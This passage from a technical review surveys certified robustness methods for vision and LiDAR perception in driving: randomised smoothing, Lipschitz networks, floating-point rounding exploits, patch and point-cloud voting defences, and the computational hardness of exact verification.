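The failure probability $\alpha$ is the chance that the defender's random samples happened to give a $p$ higher than the true probability, not the chance that an attack succeeds. If $p$ is a correct lower bound, no attack within the radius can change the majority class, but if $p$ is too high, the radius may be too large and an attack near its edge could work. With $\alpha = 0.001$, an operator issuing ten certificates a second for an hour should expect up to 36 of the 36,000 to be wrong. Smoothing is still far slower than that. Sun, Mao and Vechev needed 14 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on a high-end graphics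 card.

### Certified accuracies in 2025 and 2026

Published radii assume that pixel values run from 0 to 1. Cohen and colleagues illustrate a radius of 1 with an attacker who changes one pixel by the full 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 each. Research on Lipschitz networks often uses a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, which is less than one step per value when spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. Both radii are much smaller than the L2 change of about 12 that a limit of 8/255 per value allows on an image of 224 by 224 pixels. A sticker can cause an even larger change, and guarantees against patches use other methods.

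The table compares results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much harder set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. All the smoothing results use 10,000 noisy copies per image.

| Images | Method | Accuracy without attack | Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt (Hu and colleagues) | 85.0% | 0.14 | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, larger, with generated training images | 92.7% | 0.14 | 81.7% |
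| CIFAR-10 | The same network | 92.7% | 0.42 | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing, σ = 0.25 (Sun, Mao and Vechev) | 86.6% | 0.50 | 57.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 1.00 | 28.6% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, trained for small radii | 57.0% | 0.14 | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, trained for large radii | 41.0% | 1.00 | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 1.00 | 52.4% |

On ImageNet, smoothing certifies more than twice as many images as LipNeXt at a radius of 1. Smoothing can use any existing network, and these results use a large image-generation model to remove the noise and then a large pretrained classifier. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of images at this radius with smoothing. LipNeXt needs only one run of the network, compared with 10,000 for smoothing, and its guarantee has no failure probability. On CIFAR-10 the two methods certify much closer numbers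 of images.

In smoothing, a larger $\sigma$ can certify larger radii but lowers accuracy without attack. On CIFAR-10, noise of 0.25 gives 86.6% accuracy without attack but certifies no images at a radius of 1. Noise of 1.0 still certifies 4.9% of images at a radius of 2, but accuracy without attack drops to 48.0%. Sun, Mao and Vechev therefore let a second network choose $\sigma$ for each image. They smooth this network too, to certify that an attacker can't change its choice. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two failure probabilities add up.

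At most radii, this did better on CIFAR-10 than an earlier method of adapting the noise. The ImageNet results are less convincing, because a fixed $\sigma$ of 0.5 scored slightly higher at every reported radius up to 1.5, even though the team had also retrained the classifier for its own method. At a radius of 2, the new method certified 17.0% of images, while a fixed $\sigma$ of 0.5 certified none because of the sampling cap. A fixed $\sigma$ of 1.0, however, certified 24.0%.

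Some of the differences between Lipschitz networks are also small. Hu and colleagues report a gain of 3 percentage points over earlier work on ImageNet at the radius of 0.14. But their comparison includes an earlier network that reached 40.7% with generated training images, half a point below LipNeXt's 41.2%.

Random choices in training can produce much larger differences than that. Le and Cao trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets those choices. They stopped training each network when its accuracy reached 99.4%. They then ran α,β-CROWN for up to five minutes per image to try to certify 100 images for each network against changes of up to 0.007 per pixel. On average, 54% of the images were certified, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points across networks, and the best and worst networks were 83 points apart. For networks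 trained to detect frost in pictures of the Martian surface, the standard deviation reached 11.8 points. Le and Cao also surveyed eleven papers on certified robustness, including LipNeXt. The largest improvement in any of them was 9.85 points, and none reported a confidence interval.

The comparison is somewhat harsh on those papers, because the ten networks were not trained for robustness and the budget of 0.007 lies where the certified share falls steeply, from an average of 82% at 0.006 to 22% at 0.008. Networks designed for certification may vary far less, but nobody can tell without repeated training runs. The variation casts doubt on claims that one training method beats another by a few points, but it doesn't weaken any individual certificate, because each proof concerns one network with fixed weights.

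It also makes picking the network with the best score risky. When Le and Cao split the 100 images into two halves, the networks' scores on the two halves correlated above 0.96 for MNIST but as low as 0.31 for the Mars pictures. A network that did well on one half of the Mars pictures was often only average on the other.

### Cheaper certificates that hold on average

Most inputs a system receives are not under attack, so thousands of network runs per image are largely wasted. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace them with a quick check and accept a limited rate of wrong approvals. They first run the full smoothing certificate on 200 to 500 images of the kind the system will meet, then set a confidence threshold that noisy copies of the images that fail it rarely exceed. For each new image, the system adds noise once, runs the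 network once, and approves the image if the confidence is above the threshold. Choosing the label by majority vote still takes about 50 runs.

With a 5% tolerance, the guarantee is that on average at most 5% of future images will be approved after an attacker has changed their label. A conventional certificate instead applies to each image separately.

On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, the quick check certified and correctly classified 48.5% of images with 51 runs per image, compared with 56.1% for full smoothing with 2,000 runs. The measured rate of wrong approvals was 2.3%. At a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 28.0% for the quick check and 47.6% for full smoothing. At 0.75, the basic method gave no result.

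The fall has a simple cause. To allow for attacks of size $r$, the threshold has to meet a stricter target on unattacked images:

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.05) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, the target is 2.7% at a radius of 0.14, 0.4% at 0.5 and 0.08% at 0.75. 500 images are too few to establish a rate as low as 0.08%. Zargarbashi and colleagues extended the method to larger radii by using many more noisy copies during calibration, which they have to do only once. They also tested a version that runs the full certificate whenever the quick check fails. At a radius of 0.14, this version approved slightly more images than full smoothing and used an average of 829 runs per image.

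The 5% limit applies to the average error rate, so it gives little protection against someone who can choose when to attack. It assumes that the attacker has no influence over which unaltered images arrive, and Zargarbashi and colleagues warn that the error rate can be higher for particular classes. An attacker beside a road can wait for the kind of vehicle, light and viewing angle on which the quick check does badly. The researchers suggest uses where errors matter less, such as auditing large collections of images or deciding when to run the full certificate.

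### How rounding can void a proof

The proofs described so far treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, because the format can't represent 16,777,217. Adding a second 1 also changes nothing, but adding the two 1s together first and then adding their sum gives the correct total. A neural network adds up thousands or millions of numbers, and different software adds them in different orders. The verifier and the deployed network can therefore compute slightly different results for the same input, and if two classes are nearly tied, this is enough to change the label.

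Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding error to disprove results from MIPVerify, a verifier that is complete in theory. They darkened test images until MIPVerify could barely certify them, then searched within the allowed perturbation for images that rounding would push across the decision boundary. They tested 64 images on five common implementations of the same network. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that changed the label although MIPVerify had ruled this out. One fast implementation for graphics processors accounted for 32 of the failures, and another for 8.

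Slack in an incomplete verifier's bounds gives some protection against rounding errors. CROWN, an incomplete verifier and the predecessor of α,β-CROWN, certified none of the darkened MNIST images. But Jia and Rinard also constructed a network for which CROWN produced false certificates, so an attacker who supplies the network could exploit an incomplete verifier as well.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found wrong certifications on unaltered test images. A predecessor of α,β-CROWN wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 images for a tiny network that distinguishes the digits 0 and 1. A verifier of the same type as MIPVerify wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images for a somewhat larger network. Against smoothing, an attack succeeded on up to 21% of images, although the permitted failure probability was 0.1%.

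These percentages probably overstate the danger to a real system. The harmful images lie almost exactly at the edge of the certified radius, and an attacker who can reach the edge can often go a little beyond it. Jin and colleagues also used rounded arithmetic to measure how far the images had moved. When they used a strict upper bound on the distance instead, the highest success rate against linear digit classifiers fell from 23% to 0.16%. They did not repeat the neural-network tests with the stricter measure.

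Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius does not reliably correct for rounding errors, which grow with the number of operations and the size of the numbers. Jin and colleagues showed that attacks on a specially built classifier can succeed even with a margin of 0.1. Rounding still affects current tools. Le and Cao cite a 2025 benchmark on which 3% of verifiers' verdicts were wrong because of rounding, and report that the same verification can give different results on different hardware.

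A sound remedy is to replace every number in the calculation with a small interval, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up, and to certify only the lower end of the resulting radius. When Jin and colleagues did this for random linear classifiers, the attack stopped working entirely. For a neural network, the intervals also have to cover the rounding in the software that runs it. Jia and Rinard therefore want verifiers to state which implementations their results apply to. A manufacturer that moves a certified network to a faster chip with less precise arithmetic may have to verify it again, even if its weights are unchanged.

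## Guarantees against patches, injected points and captured sensors

Stickers, false LiDAR points and captured sensors can cause large changes, but only to one region of a picture, a limited number of points, or a limited number of sensors.

Certificates against such attacks all rely on arranging the computation so that an attack of limited extent reaches only a limited part of it, then taking a vote or cross-checking the parts. Suppose a classifier labels 100 separate tiles of a picture and the most common label wins. A sticker that overlaps at most four tiles can change at most four votes. If "stop sign" leads by 60 votes to 30, it still wins by at least 56 to 34, whatever the sticker shows.

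The drawback is that a tile contains very little of the scene. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) reports that an earlier defence, which votes over small image regions, classified only 44.4% of ImageNet pictures correctly without any attack and certified 14.0% of all pictures against a patch covering 2% of the image.

### Masking a picture twice

PatchCleanser gives the classifier nearly the whole picture and hides one part of it at a time. On a picture 224 pixels square, a patch covering 2% is about 32 pixels wide. The defence uses 36 square masks in overlapping positions, spaced so that at least one of them hides the whole patch wherever the attacker puts it. If neighbouring masks start $s$ pixels apart and the patch is $p$ pixels wide, each mask has to be at least

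$$m = p + s - 1$$

pixels wide. Here $s$ is 33, so the masks are 64 pixels wide and each blacks out about 8% of the picture. The defence then works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on 36 copies of the picture, each with one mask. If all the copies get the same label, output it.
2. If they disagree, take each copy whose label differs from the most common one and add every mask to it in turn. If its label stays the same under all these second masks, output that label. Otherwise, discard the copy.
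3. If no minority label survives, output the most common label from the first round.

The proof assumes that the classifier labels the unattacked picture correctly under each mask alone and under every pair of masks. An attacker then adds a patch, and some mask, say mask 17, covers it completely. The copy with mask 17 contains none of the patch, so the classifier labels it correctly.

This rules out a wrong answer at each step. The copies can't all get the same wrong label in the first round, because the copy with mask 17 gets the right one. A wrong minority label can't stay the same under every second mask, because adding mask 17 hides the patch and restores the right label. The defence also can't output a wrong majority label, because the copy with mask 17 would then be in the minority, its label would stay the same under every second mask, and the defence would already have output it.

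Checking the assumption takes 666 runs of the classifier per picture, one for each of the 36 single masks and 630 pairs. It also requires the true label and an unattacked picture, so the certificate applies to labelled test images. For a new picture, agreement among the masked copies doesn't prove that the label is right, because the classifier may be wrong about that picture under one of the masks. Xiang and colleagues therefore present certified accuracy as an estimate of robustness in use, without guaranteeing the result for any individual picture.

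With a vision transformer, a common type of image classifier, PatchCleanser certified 62.1% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2% of the image. The best earlier defence had certified 26.0%. Without an attack, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of images correctly, compared with 84.8% for the undefended network.

Certified accuracy falls slowly as the patch grows, to 46.1% for a patch 64 pixels wide and 20.5% for one 112 pixels wide. On a road, a sticker covers more of the camera's picture as the car approaches. A sticker 32 pixels wide at 20 metres is about 64 pixels wide at 10. The designer has to choose the masks for the largest patch expected, and the proof doesn't hold if the real one is larger.

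Certified accuracy also depends on the shape and number of patches. In a test by Xiang and colleagues on 500 pictures, certified accuracy against a patch covering 1% of the picture was 68.2% when the patch had to be square and 49.8% when it could be any rectangle. It was 45.8% against two separate 1% patches and 63.2% against a single 2% patch, although both attacks alter the same number of pixels.

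The full defence took 0.67 seconds per picture on one graphics card of that time. A car at 50 km/h travels about 9 metres in that interval. With fewer masks, the defence took 0.08 seconds but certified only 44.3%. The team suggests running it on some frames of a video, or spreading the masked copies over several cards.

An older defence, Minority Reports, uses similar masks only to detect an attack. It certified up to 74.3% of pictures in the same team's comparison, but an attacker can trigger its alarm on every frame. That may be acceptable if a person can take over, but a driverless car still has to choose an action.

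### From one label to a street scene

Later work on patches has mostly refined this method. *PatchCURE* (2023) also applies the masks to the network's intermediate values, so the layers before that point need to run only once. The guarantee then holds only if a patch affects a limited region of those values. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) keeps the masking but trains the classifier differently, because a single wrong label under any pair of masks voids the certificate.

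*PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends certification to classifiers that give a picture several labels, such as "car", "pedestrian" and "traffic light" for a street scene. It builds on PatchCleanser, which it still describes as the state of the art for pictures with a single label.

A planner needs to know where each object is as well as what it is. For object detectors, Xiang and colleagues point to DetectorGuard, a 2021 defence by two members of the team, which certifies against patches that hide an object. Patches that make a false object appear need a separate proof. The 62.1% result is for images with one label each, so it doesn't measure how reliable a driving system's bounding boxes are.

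### Voting over random samples of points

*PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) applies voting to point clouds. It classifies an object from a small random sample of its points, repeats this thousands of times with new samples, and returns the most common label. If the attacker has altered only a few points, most samples contain none of them.

The main tests used ModelNet40, a collection of computer-drawn objects in 40 classes, with 2,048 points per object. Each of the 10,000 samples contained 16 points. If the attacker moves 30 of the 2,048 points anywhere they like, about 79% of samples contain no altered point. The attacker may control the classifier's answer on the other 21%, and could turn them all from the right class to its nearest rival, which narrows the lead by up to twice that share. The general condition for a certificate is

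$$p_1 - p_2 > 2\left(1 - \frac{\binom{n-r}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right)$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of samples won by the leading class and its nearest rival, $n$ is the number of points, $r$ the number the attacker moves and $k$ the sample size. The fraction is the share of samples without an altered point. In this case, the leading class has to be ahead by about 42 percentage points. PointGuard certified 69.7% of the test objects at this budget, while a published attack reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to zero.

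As with randomised smoothing, the shares are estimated from random samples, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Samples with fewer points are less likely to contain an altered point, but a classifier has more trouble recognising a chair or a car from them.

PointGuard's certified accuracy against deleted points is close to the accuracy measured for DUP-Net, a defence without a proof that discards isolated points before classifying the rest. Liu and colleagues compared the two when an attacker deleted 150 points. DUP-Net classified 57.7% of objects correctly under the one attack its designers had tried, while PointGuard certified 53.5% against every possible deletion of 150 points.

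### Voting over fixed groups

*PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) removed the randomness. It puts each point into exactly one group and gives each group one vote. It chooses the group by applying a hash function to the point's coordinates. A hash function is a fixed calculation that scatters its results evenly but always gives the same result for the same input, so adding a false point never moves the real ones to other groups. The false point changes the contents of one group, and therefore at most one vote.

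Suppose there are 400 groups, and 300 vote "car" while 60 vote "truck". Each false point can turn one "car" vote into a "truck" vote, which cuts the lead of 240 by two. After 120 false points, both classes have 180 votes. PointCert breaks ties by a fixed order of the classes, so the label withstands 120 false points if "car" comes first in that order and 119 if "truck" does. In general, the number of points tolerated is

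$$t = \left\lfloor \frac{M_1 - M_2}{2\tau} \right\rfloor$$

where $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the votes for the two classes, with one vote added to $M_2$ if the rival wins ties. The brackets mean rounding down. The factor $\tau$ is the number of groups that one altered point can affect, which is 1 for an added or deleted point.

For a moved point, $\tau$ is 2, because the point disappears from one group and usually turns up in another. The same vote therefore withstands only 60 moved points. Counting false LiDAR echoes as moved points is often right. If the sensor keeps one echo per pulse, a false echo replaces the real point on that beam. It adds a point without replacing one only where the pulse would otherwise have hit nothing, as in open sky.

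PointCert divides an object's points into 400 groups, classifies each group separately and takes a vote. On ModelNet40 objects with 10,000 points each, it certified 79% against an attacker who could add, delete or move 50 points. Certification required the winning label to lead by at least 200 votes. Each group had only about 25 points, so Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier on groups of that size.

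In the same test, PointGuard certified no objects, but this result overstates the difference between the two methods. The PointCert team set PointGuard's sample size to 256 points so that both defences had similar accuracy without an attack. When 50 of 10,000 points are moved, about 73% of such samples contain at least one moved point, so even a unanimous vote cannot meet PointGuard's condition. With samples of 16 points, the share would be under 8%. PointGuard could then certify some objects, but it would be less accurate without an attack.

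### From a single object to a whole sweep

Whether voting could cover the larger LiDAR attacks depends on how many points the sensor supplies. A 16-beam LiDAR that measures every 0.2 degrees makes 28,800 measurements per turn, rounded here to 30,000 points per sweep. If each group has 25 points, as in the PointCert tests, there are 1,200 groups. Even a unanimous vote would then tolerate at most 600 added points, or 300 that replace real ones, which would be enough for the 200-point budget of 2020.

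It would not be enough against 6,000 false points, which is within the range that later spoofing equipment has reached. To withstand 6,000 added points, the winning class needs a lead of 12,000 votes, which requires at least 12,000 groups even if they all agree, or 2.5 points per group. The hash function would leave about 8% of those groups empty, and empty groups don't vote, so about 13,500 groups would be needed, with an average of 2.2 points in each. If every false point replaces a real one, the lead has to be 24,000 votes, and the voting groups have an average of 1.25 points each.

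A single point has a position but no shape, so a classifier can't use it to tell a car from a hedge. A sensor with four times as many beams would help somewhat, giving nearly ten points per group for 6,000 added points, but the spoofing equipment might also be able to inject more points into a denser sensor.

The task is harder on a street than in these tests, where each cloud contained only one object. In a full sweep split into 12,000 groups, even a nearby car that returned 2,000 points would appear in only about 15% of the groups. The other 85% would have no points from the car on which to base a vote.

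Grouping the points by direction would confine a narrow beam of false points to a few groups, much as a mask confines a patch. But the untouched groups would contain points from other directions, which provide no evidence about whether there is a car in the attacked direction.

An attacker who exceeds the budget can also obtain a certificate for the wrong answer. Suppose PointCert certifies a sweep's label against 120 changes. If the attacker added fewer than 120 points, removing them would not change the label, so the attack did not change it either. But 6,000 false points spread over 400 groups average 15 per group. If they made 350 groups vote for a car that isn't there, PointCert would certify the false car against at least 150 further points.

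Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certificates in general don't show that an input is clean, since an attacked input can have one too. They also warn that attackers can use certificates to narrow their search, because a certificate identifies where the label can't change. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

### Recovering the truth when some sensors are captured

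If the budget is a number of captured sensors, there are no points or pixels to count. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out when a system can still recover the truth. They describe the system by its state, a list of numbers such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed at which the gap is closing:

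$$x^{(t+1)} = A\,x^{(t)}, \qquad y^{(t)} = C\,x^{(t)} + e^{(t)}$$

Here $x^{(t)}$ is the state at time $t$, the matrix $A$ describes how the state changes from one moment to the next, and $C$ describes how each sensor's reading depends on it. The attacker adds $e^{(t)}$ to the readings, where $e^{(t)}$ is zero for untouched sensors and can take any value for up to $q$ captured ones.

The system can recover the state if and only if, whichever $2q$ sensors are removed, the readings from the rest still determine the state.

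To see why the number is $2q$, suppose the states "20 metres" and "40 metres" differ in the readings of only two sensors, and the attacker can capture one. The first sensor reports 20 and the second reports 40. Either the car is at 20 metres and the attacker captured the second sensor, or it is at 40 metres and the attacker captured the first. The readings are the same in both cases, so no software can tell them apart. If a third sensor also measures the distance, at least two of the three readings are correct, so software can use the majority value.

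Whether a system can withstand captured sensors depends on what its sensors measure, not just how many there are. A vehicle with two sensors that measure distance and twenty that measure only closing speed can't withstand the capture of even one, because removing both distance sensors leaves nothing that measures distance. A vehicle with three distance sensors and no others can withstand the capture of one, since successive distance measurements also give the speed.

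Fawzi and colleagues assume that the readings have no ordinary noise, that they depend linearly on the state, and that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout. A camera image doesn't depend linearly on the distance to a car. A designer could instead run a separate detector on each sensor and compare the distances they report, but detectors disagree a little even without an attack, so the comparison needs a tolerance, and an attacker can shift a reading within it. Errors that no attacker caused also count against $q$. If fog has already made the camera's estimate badly wrong, a vehicle with three distance estimates can't withstand the capture of another sensor.

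The most important assumption is which sensors one attacker can reach. A car with a camera, a LiDAR and a radar can outvote one false distance if the attacker captures only one sensor. But researchers have built single objects that fool camera and LiDAR together, and two sensors that report the same false distance would outvote the correct one. Three LiDARs of the same model on one roof may all be in range of the same laser. So $q$ must be the largest number of sensors that one attack can affect at once.

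### Certificates for fused camera and LiDAR models

Many driving systems feed all the sensors into one network, so there are no separate answers to compare. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the attacker can alter every sensor at once, but only a limited number of elements in each, such as pixels, LiDAR points or frames of video or sound. Like PointGuard, MMCert classifies many random samples and takes a vote, but it samples each sensor separately, so a designer can draw fewer elements from the sensor that is easier to attack.

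One test used a network that marks the free road surface in KITTI scenes from a colour picture and a depth picture. Each sample contained 9,000 of the colour picture's 465,750 pixels and 1,000 pixels from the depth picture. MMCert certified more of the road than an older method that samples both pictures together.

However, with these settings, the formula in Wang and colleagues' theorem gives a limit of only roughly 20 altered pixels in each picture, even where all the votes agree. A patch covering 2% of the same picture would alter about 9,300. The limit is low partly because the team drew only 100 samples and had to allow for error across hundreds of thousands of pixel labels. More samples would raise it only to about 30, because beyond that most samples contain an altered pixel. MMCert lets the attacker alter pixels anywhere in the picture, which makes each pixel harder to defend against,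 but a patch attack doesn't need that freedom.

In a second test, a network judged people's emotions from video and sound. MMCert certified more than 40% of the clips against changes to eight video frames and eight audio frames, while the older method certified none. At ten of each, MMCert's certified accuracy also fell to zero.

*COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) certifies camera-LiDAR detectors against changes in the angle or distance of the car ahead. The detector must still report the car with a confidence of at least 0.8 throughout a given range of angles or distances. The picture and the point cloud change together, as they would for a real car. The guarantee does not cover false points or stickers.

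COMMIT divides the range into small steps and applies randomised smoothing at each one, with different amounts of noise for the two sensors. The certificate at each step has to cover the positions up to the next. The guarantee assumes that, within a small enough step, the picture and the point cloud never change by more than they do at its ends. Huang and colleagues checked this assumption by experiment but did not prove it.

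In the CARLA driving simulator, the best certified detection rate under rotation was 100%. The team also certified how well the reported box overlaps the real car. The gain from combining sensors is less certain for this measure, because the paper gives the maximum as 48.39% in the abstract and 53.23% in the introduction.

### Certified budgets beside measured attacks

The table compares what each method certifies with what attackers have been able to do.

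| Method | Certified budget | Result | Measured attack capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser (Xiang and colleagues) | One square patch covering 2% of the picture | 62.1% of ImageNet pictures | No fixed limit, since attackers choose the size of a sticker |
| PointGuard (Liu and colleagues) | 30 moved points out of 2,048 | 69.7% of ModelNet40 objects | About 60 injected points in 2019, 200 around 2020, and later up to 4,200 in a chosen shape and 19,182 without one |
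| PointCert (Zhang and colleagues) | 50 added, deleted or moved points out of 10,000 | 79% of ModelNet40 objects | As for PointGuard |
| Secure state estimation (Fawzi and colleagues) | Any readings from $q$ sensors | Every state, if the $2q$ condition holds | Single objects that fool two sensors, camera and LiDAR |
| MMCert (Wang and colleagues) | Eight video frames and eight sound frames | Over 40% of emotion clips | No measurement in these units |
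| COMMIT (Huang and colleagues) | A range of rotations of the car ahead | 100% detection in simulation | No equipment needed, since any driver can turn a car |

Only the two point-cloud methods have budgets counted in points, the same unit as a measured attack. Both certified fewer than the 200 points that attackers could already inject when the papers appeared. The comparison is rough because the certificates concern single objects and the attacks full sweeps, and a larger cloud can be divided into more groups. Neither budget came from measuring a LiDAR attack. Each is one value on a curve of certified accuracy, which falls as the number of altered points rises and reaches zero once those points could change enough votes to overturn any majority.

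## Why guarantees are hard to extend to real sensors

Certified budgets are still small compared with what attackers have done to real sensors. Better methods and faster computers may close part of that gap, but there are five arguments that they can't close all of it. There is a serious objection to each, and the arguments about today's proof methods are weaker than those about what a sensor can record.

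### Measuring the set of possible readings

A designer has to specify $A(x)$ before starting a proof. A per-pixel limit on a digital picture is exact by definition, but for a real sensor, someone has to measure what an attacker can make it record. Even an exact limit can leave out real attacks. Cullen and colleagues note that the usual distance limits are unlikely to cover a rotated or shifted picture.

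A designer could avoid precise measurement by choosing a larger set that is sure to contain every attack, since a proof over a large set also covers every smaller set inside it. But the proof must then cover readings that no attacker can cause, and it fails if even one of them is harmful.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, ran into long proof times on a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They took five inputs to one of its small networks and tried to prove that the network's advice would stay the same when each input value changed by up to a set limit. At one input, the proof took 6 seconds for a limit of 0.01, 22 minutes for 0.05 and about four hours for 0.1. At another, their verifier proved that the advice was stable up to 0.025 but found an input within 0.05 that changed it. If real disturbances never exceeded 0.02, the advice would stay the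 same there, but a designer who had chosen 0.05 to be cautious would have no certificate.

The network in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) also certifies fewer pictures as the radius grows, from 41.1% of ImageNet pictures at an L2 radius of 1 to 24.8% at a radius of 2.

For a LiDAR, physics alone is enough to define a set that surely contains every spoofing attack, in which each beam may report any distance, any brightness or no echo at all. But this set also contains the genuine reading of every other scene, so a detector that was stable across all of it would have to give the same answer on a crowded street and an empty one. A useful set has to be smaller, and its size then depends again on measurements of attackers' equipment.

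### The cost of exact proofs

Even with $A(x)$ written down, an exact verifier may take impractically long. Katz and colleagues argued that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The task is to decide whether any input within given linear limits produces an output that also falls within given linear limits. Deciding whether an attacker can set off the alarm in the toy network is an example.

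A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, and here one run of the network confirms a successful attack. But nobody has found a method that solves every case in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A polynomial-time method for one NP-complete problem would give one for all of them, and most computer scientists doubt that any exists.

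The proof turns a known NP-complete puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the solver has to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause holds. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a network can compute "not $x$" as $1 - x$, and a single relu can evaluate a clause with the terms $a$, $b$ and $c$:

$$y = 1 - \text{relu}(1 - a - b - c)$$

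The result for each clause is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the results for all $n$ clauses, and the verifier has to decide whether the total can reach $n$. The total can reach $n$ only if the puzzle has a solution, so a fast exact verifier could also be used to solve the puzzle quickly.

The construction has a snag, because a network's inputs can take any value between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues added a part that was meant to exclude values in the middle. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that it let every value through. They replaced it with

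$$z = \text{relu}(\tfrac{1}{2} - x) + \text{relu}(x - \tfrac{1}{2}) - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

which is zero only when $x$ is exactly 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues later repaired their own version in a slightly different way, so the result stands. Sälzer and Lange also proved that the problem is already hard for networks with just one layer.

Relus make verification difficult. Once a verifier has fixed which relus pass a positive number and which output zero, the network is linear and standard methods solve the problem quickly. Verification therefore takes polynomial time if the number of relus stays below a fixed limit. But each of the aircraft networks has 300 relus, which allow about $2 \times 10^{90}$ combinations of these two states.

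However, NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and other networks can be easier to verify. Katz and colleagues completed their proofs in hours or less because their verifier could ignore most of the relus. Engineers can also make verification easier through training. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) set many weights to zero, which made some intractable problems tractable. They then trained the relus to keep the same state under every perturbation within the budget, which left the verifier fewer cases to split and made verification another 4 to 13 times faster.

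This answers the theoretical argument, but the networks that people verify this way are still small. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses seven-layer networks. Its largest pictures are 64 pixels square, from a reduced version of ImageNet called TinyImageNet, and the budget for them is 1/255 per value. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) uses the same budget for its larger pictures, and its gains over earlier methods require extra computing time. For complete verification, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) used a cluster whose machines each had four H100 graphics processors. One colour frame from a high-definition camera has about 6.2 million values, compared with 12,288 in a TinyImageNet picture.

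It is hard to judge which kind of proof will reach that size first. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that eight teams entered the 2025 competition, which ran every tool on hardware of equal cost. But Cullen and colleagues point out that the competition has not compared these tools with smoothing or Lipschitz networks, which avoid exact verification.

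### Smoothing on large pictures

Randomised smoothing works with networks of any size, but it certifies an L2 radius, which converts badly into a limit per pixel. If an attacker changes each of $d$ values by $\varepsilon$, the L2 distance is $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. The radius of 1.16 from the earlier example, on a picture with 150,528 values, therefore guarantees only

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1.16}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.0030 \approx \frac{0.76}{255}$$

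A stored picture can only change in whole steps of 1/255, so this per-pixel budget contains nothing but the original picture. The certificate still has some value, because the L2 radius also covers larger changes to fewer pixels. The same radius guarantees less and less per pixel as pictures grow:

| Picture | Number of values | Guaranteed change per value |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 by 32 pixels | 3,072 | 5.3/255 |
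| ImageNet, 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | 0.76/255 |
| High-definition frame, 1,920 by 1,080 pixels | 6,220,800 | 0.12/255 |

*Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (2020) explains the problem geometrically. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ moves a picture by about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, but the certified radius is about $4\sigma$ at best. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a typical noisy copy of an ImageNet picture lies 194 from the original, while the certificate in the example reaches 1.16. The paper describes this argument as far from rigorous.

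Some researchers hoped that another kind of noise would suit per-pixel limits better than the Gaussian. Three papers from 2020 proved limits on what any replacement could achieve. They use the family of $L_q$ distances,

$$\lVert v \rVert_q = \left(\textstyle\sum_i |v_i|^q\right)^{1/q}$$

where $q = 2$ gives the L2 distance, and larger values of $q$ give more weight to the largest single change. As $q$ goes to infinity, only that change counts, which gives the per-pixel limit.

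Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied noise drawn independently for each value from one symmetric distribution. For $q$ above 2, the largest certifiable radius shrinks at least as fast as $1/d^{1/2 - 1/q}$. For the per-pixel limit, their bound is

$$r \le \frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{2d}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p_1}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{p_2}}\right)$$

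where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the leading class and its nearest rival. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_1 = 0.99$ and $p_2 = 0.01$, no such noise can certify more than 2.3/255 on an ImageNet picture. Gaussian noise, at 0.76/255, is already within a factor of about three of that.

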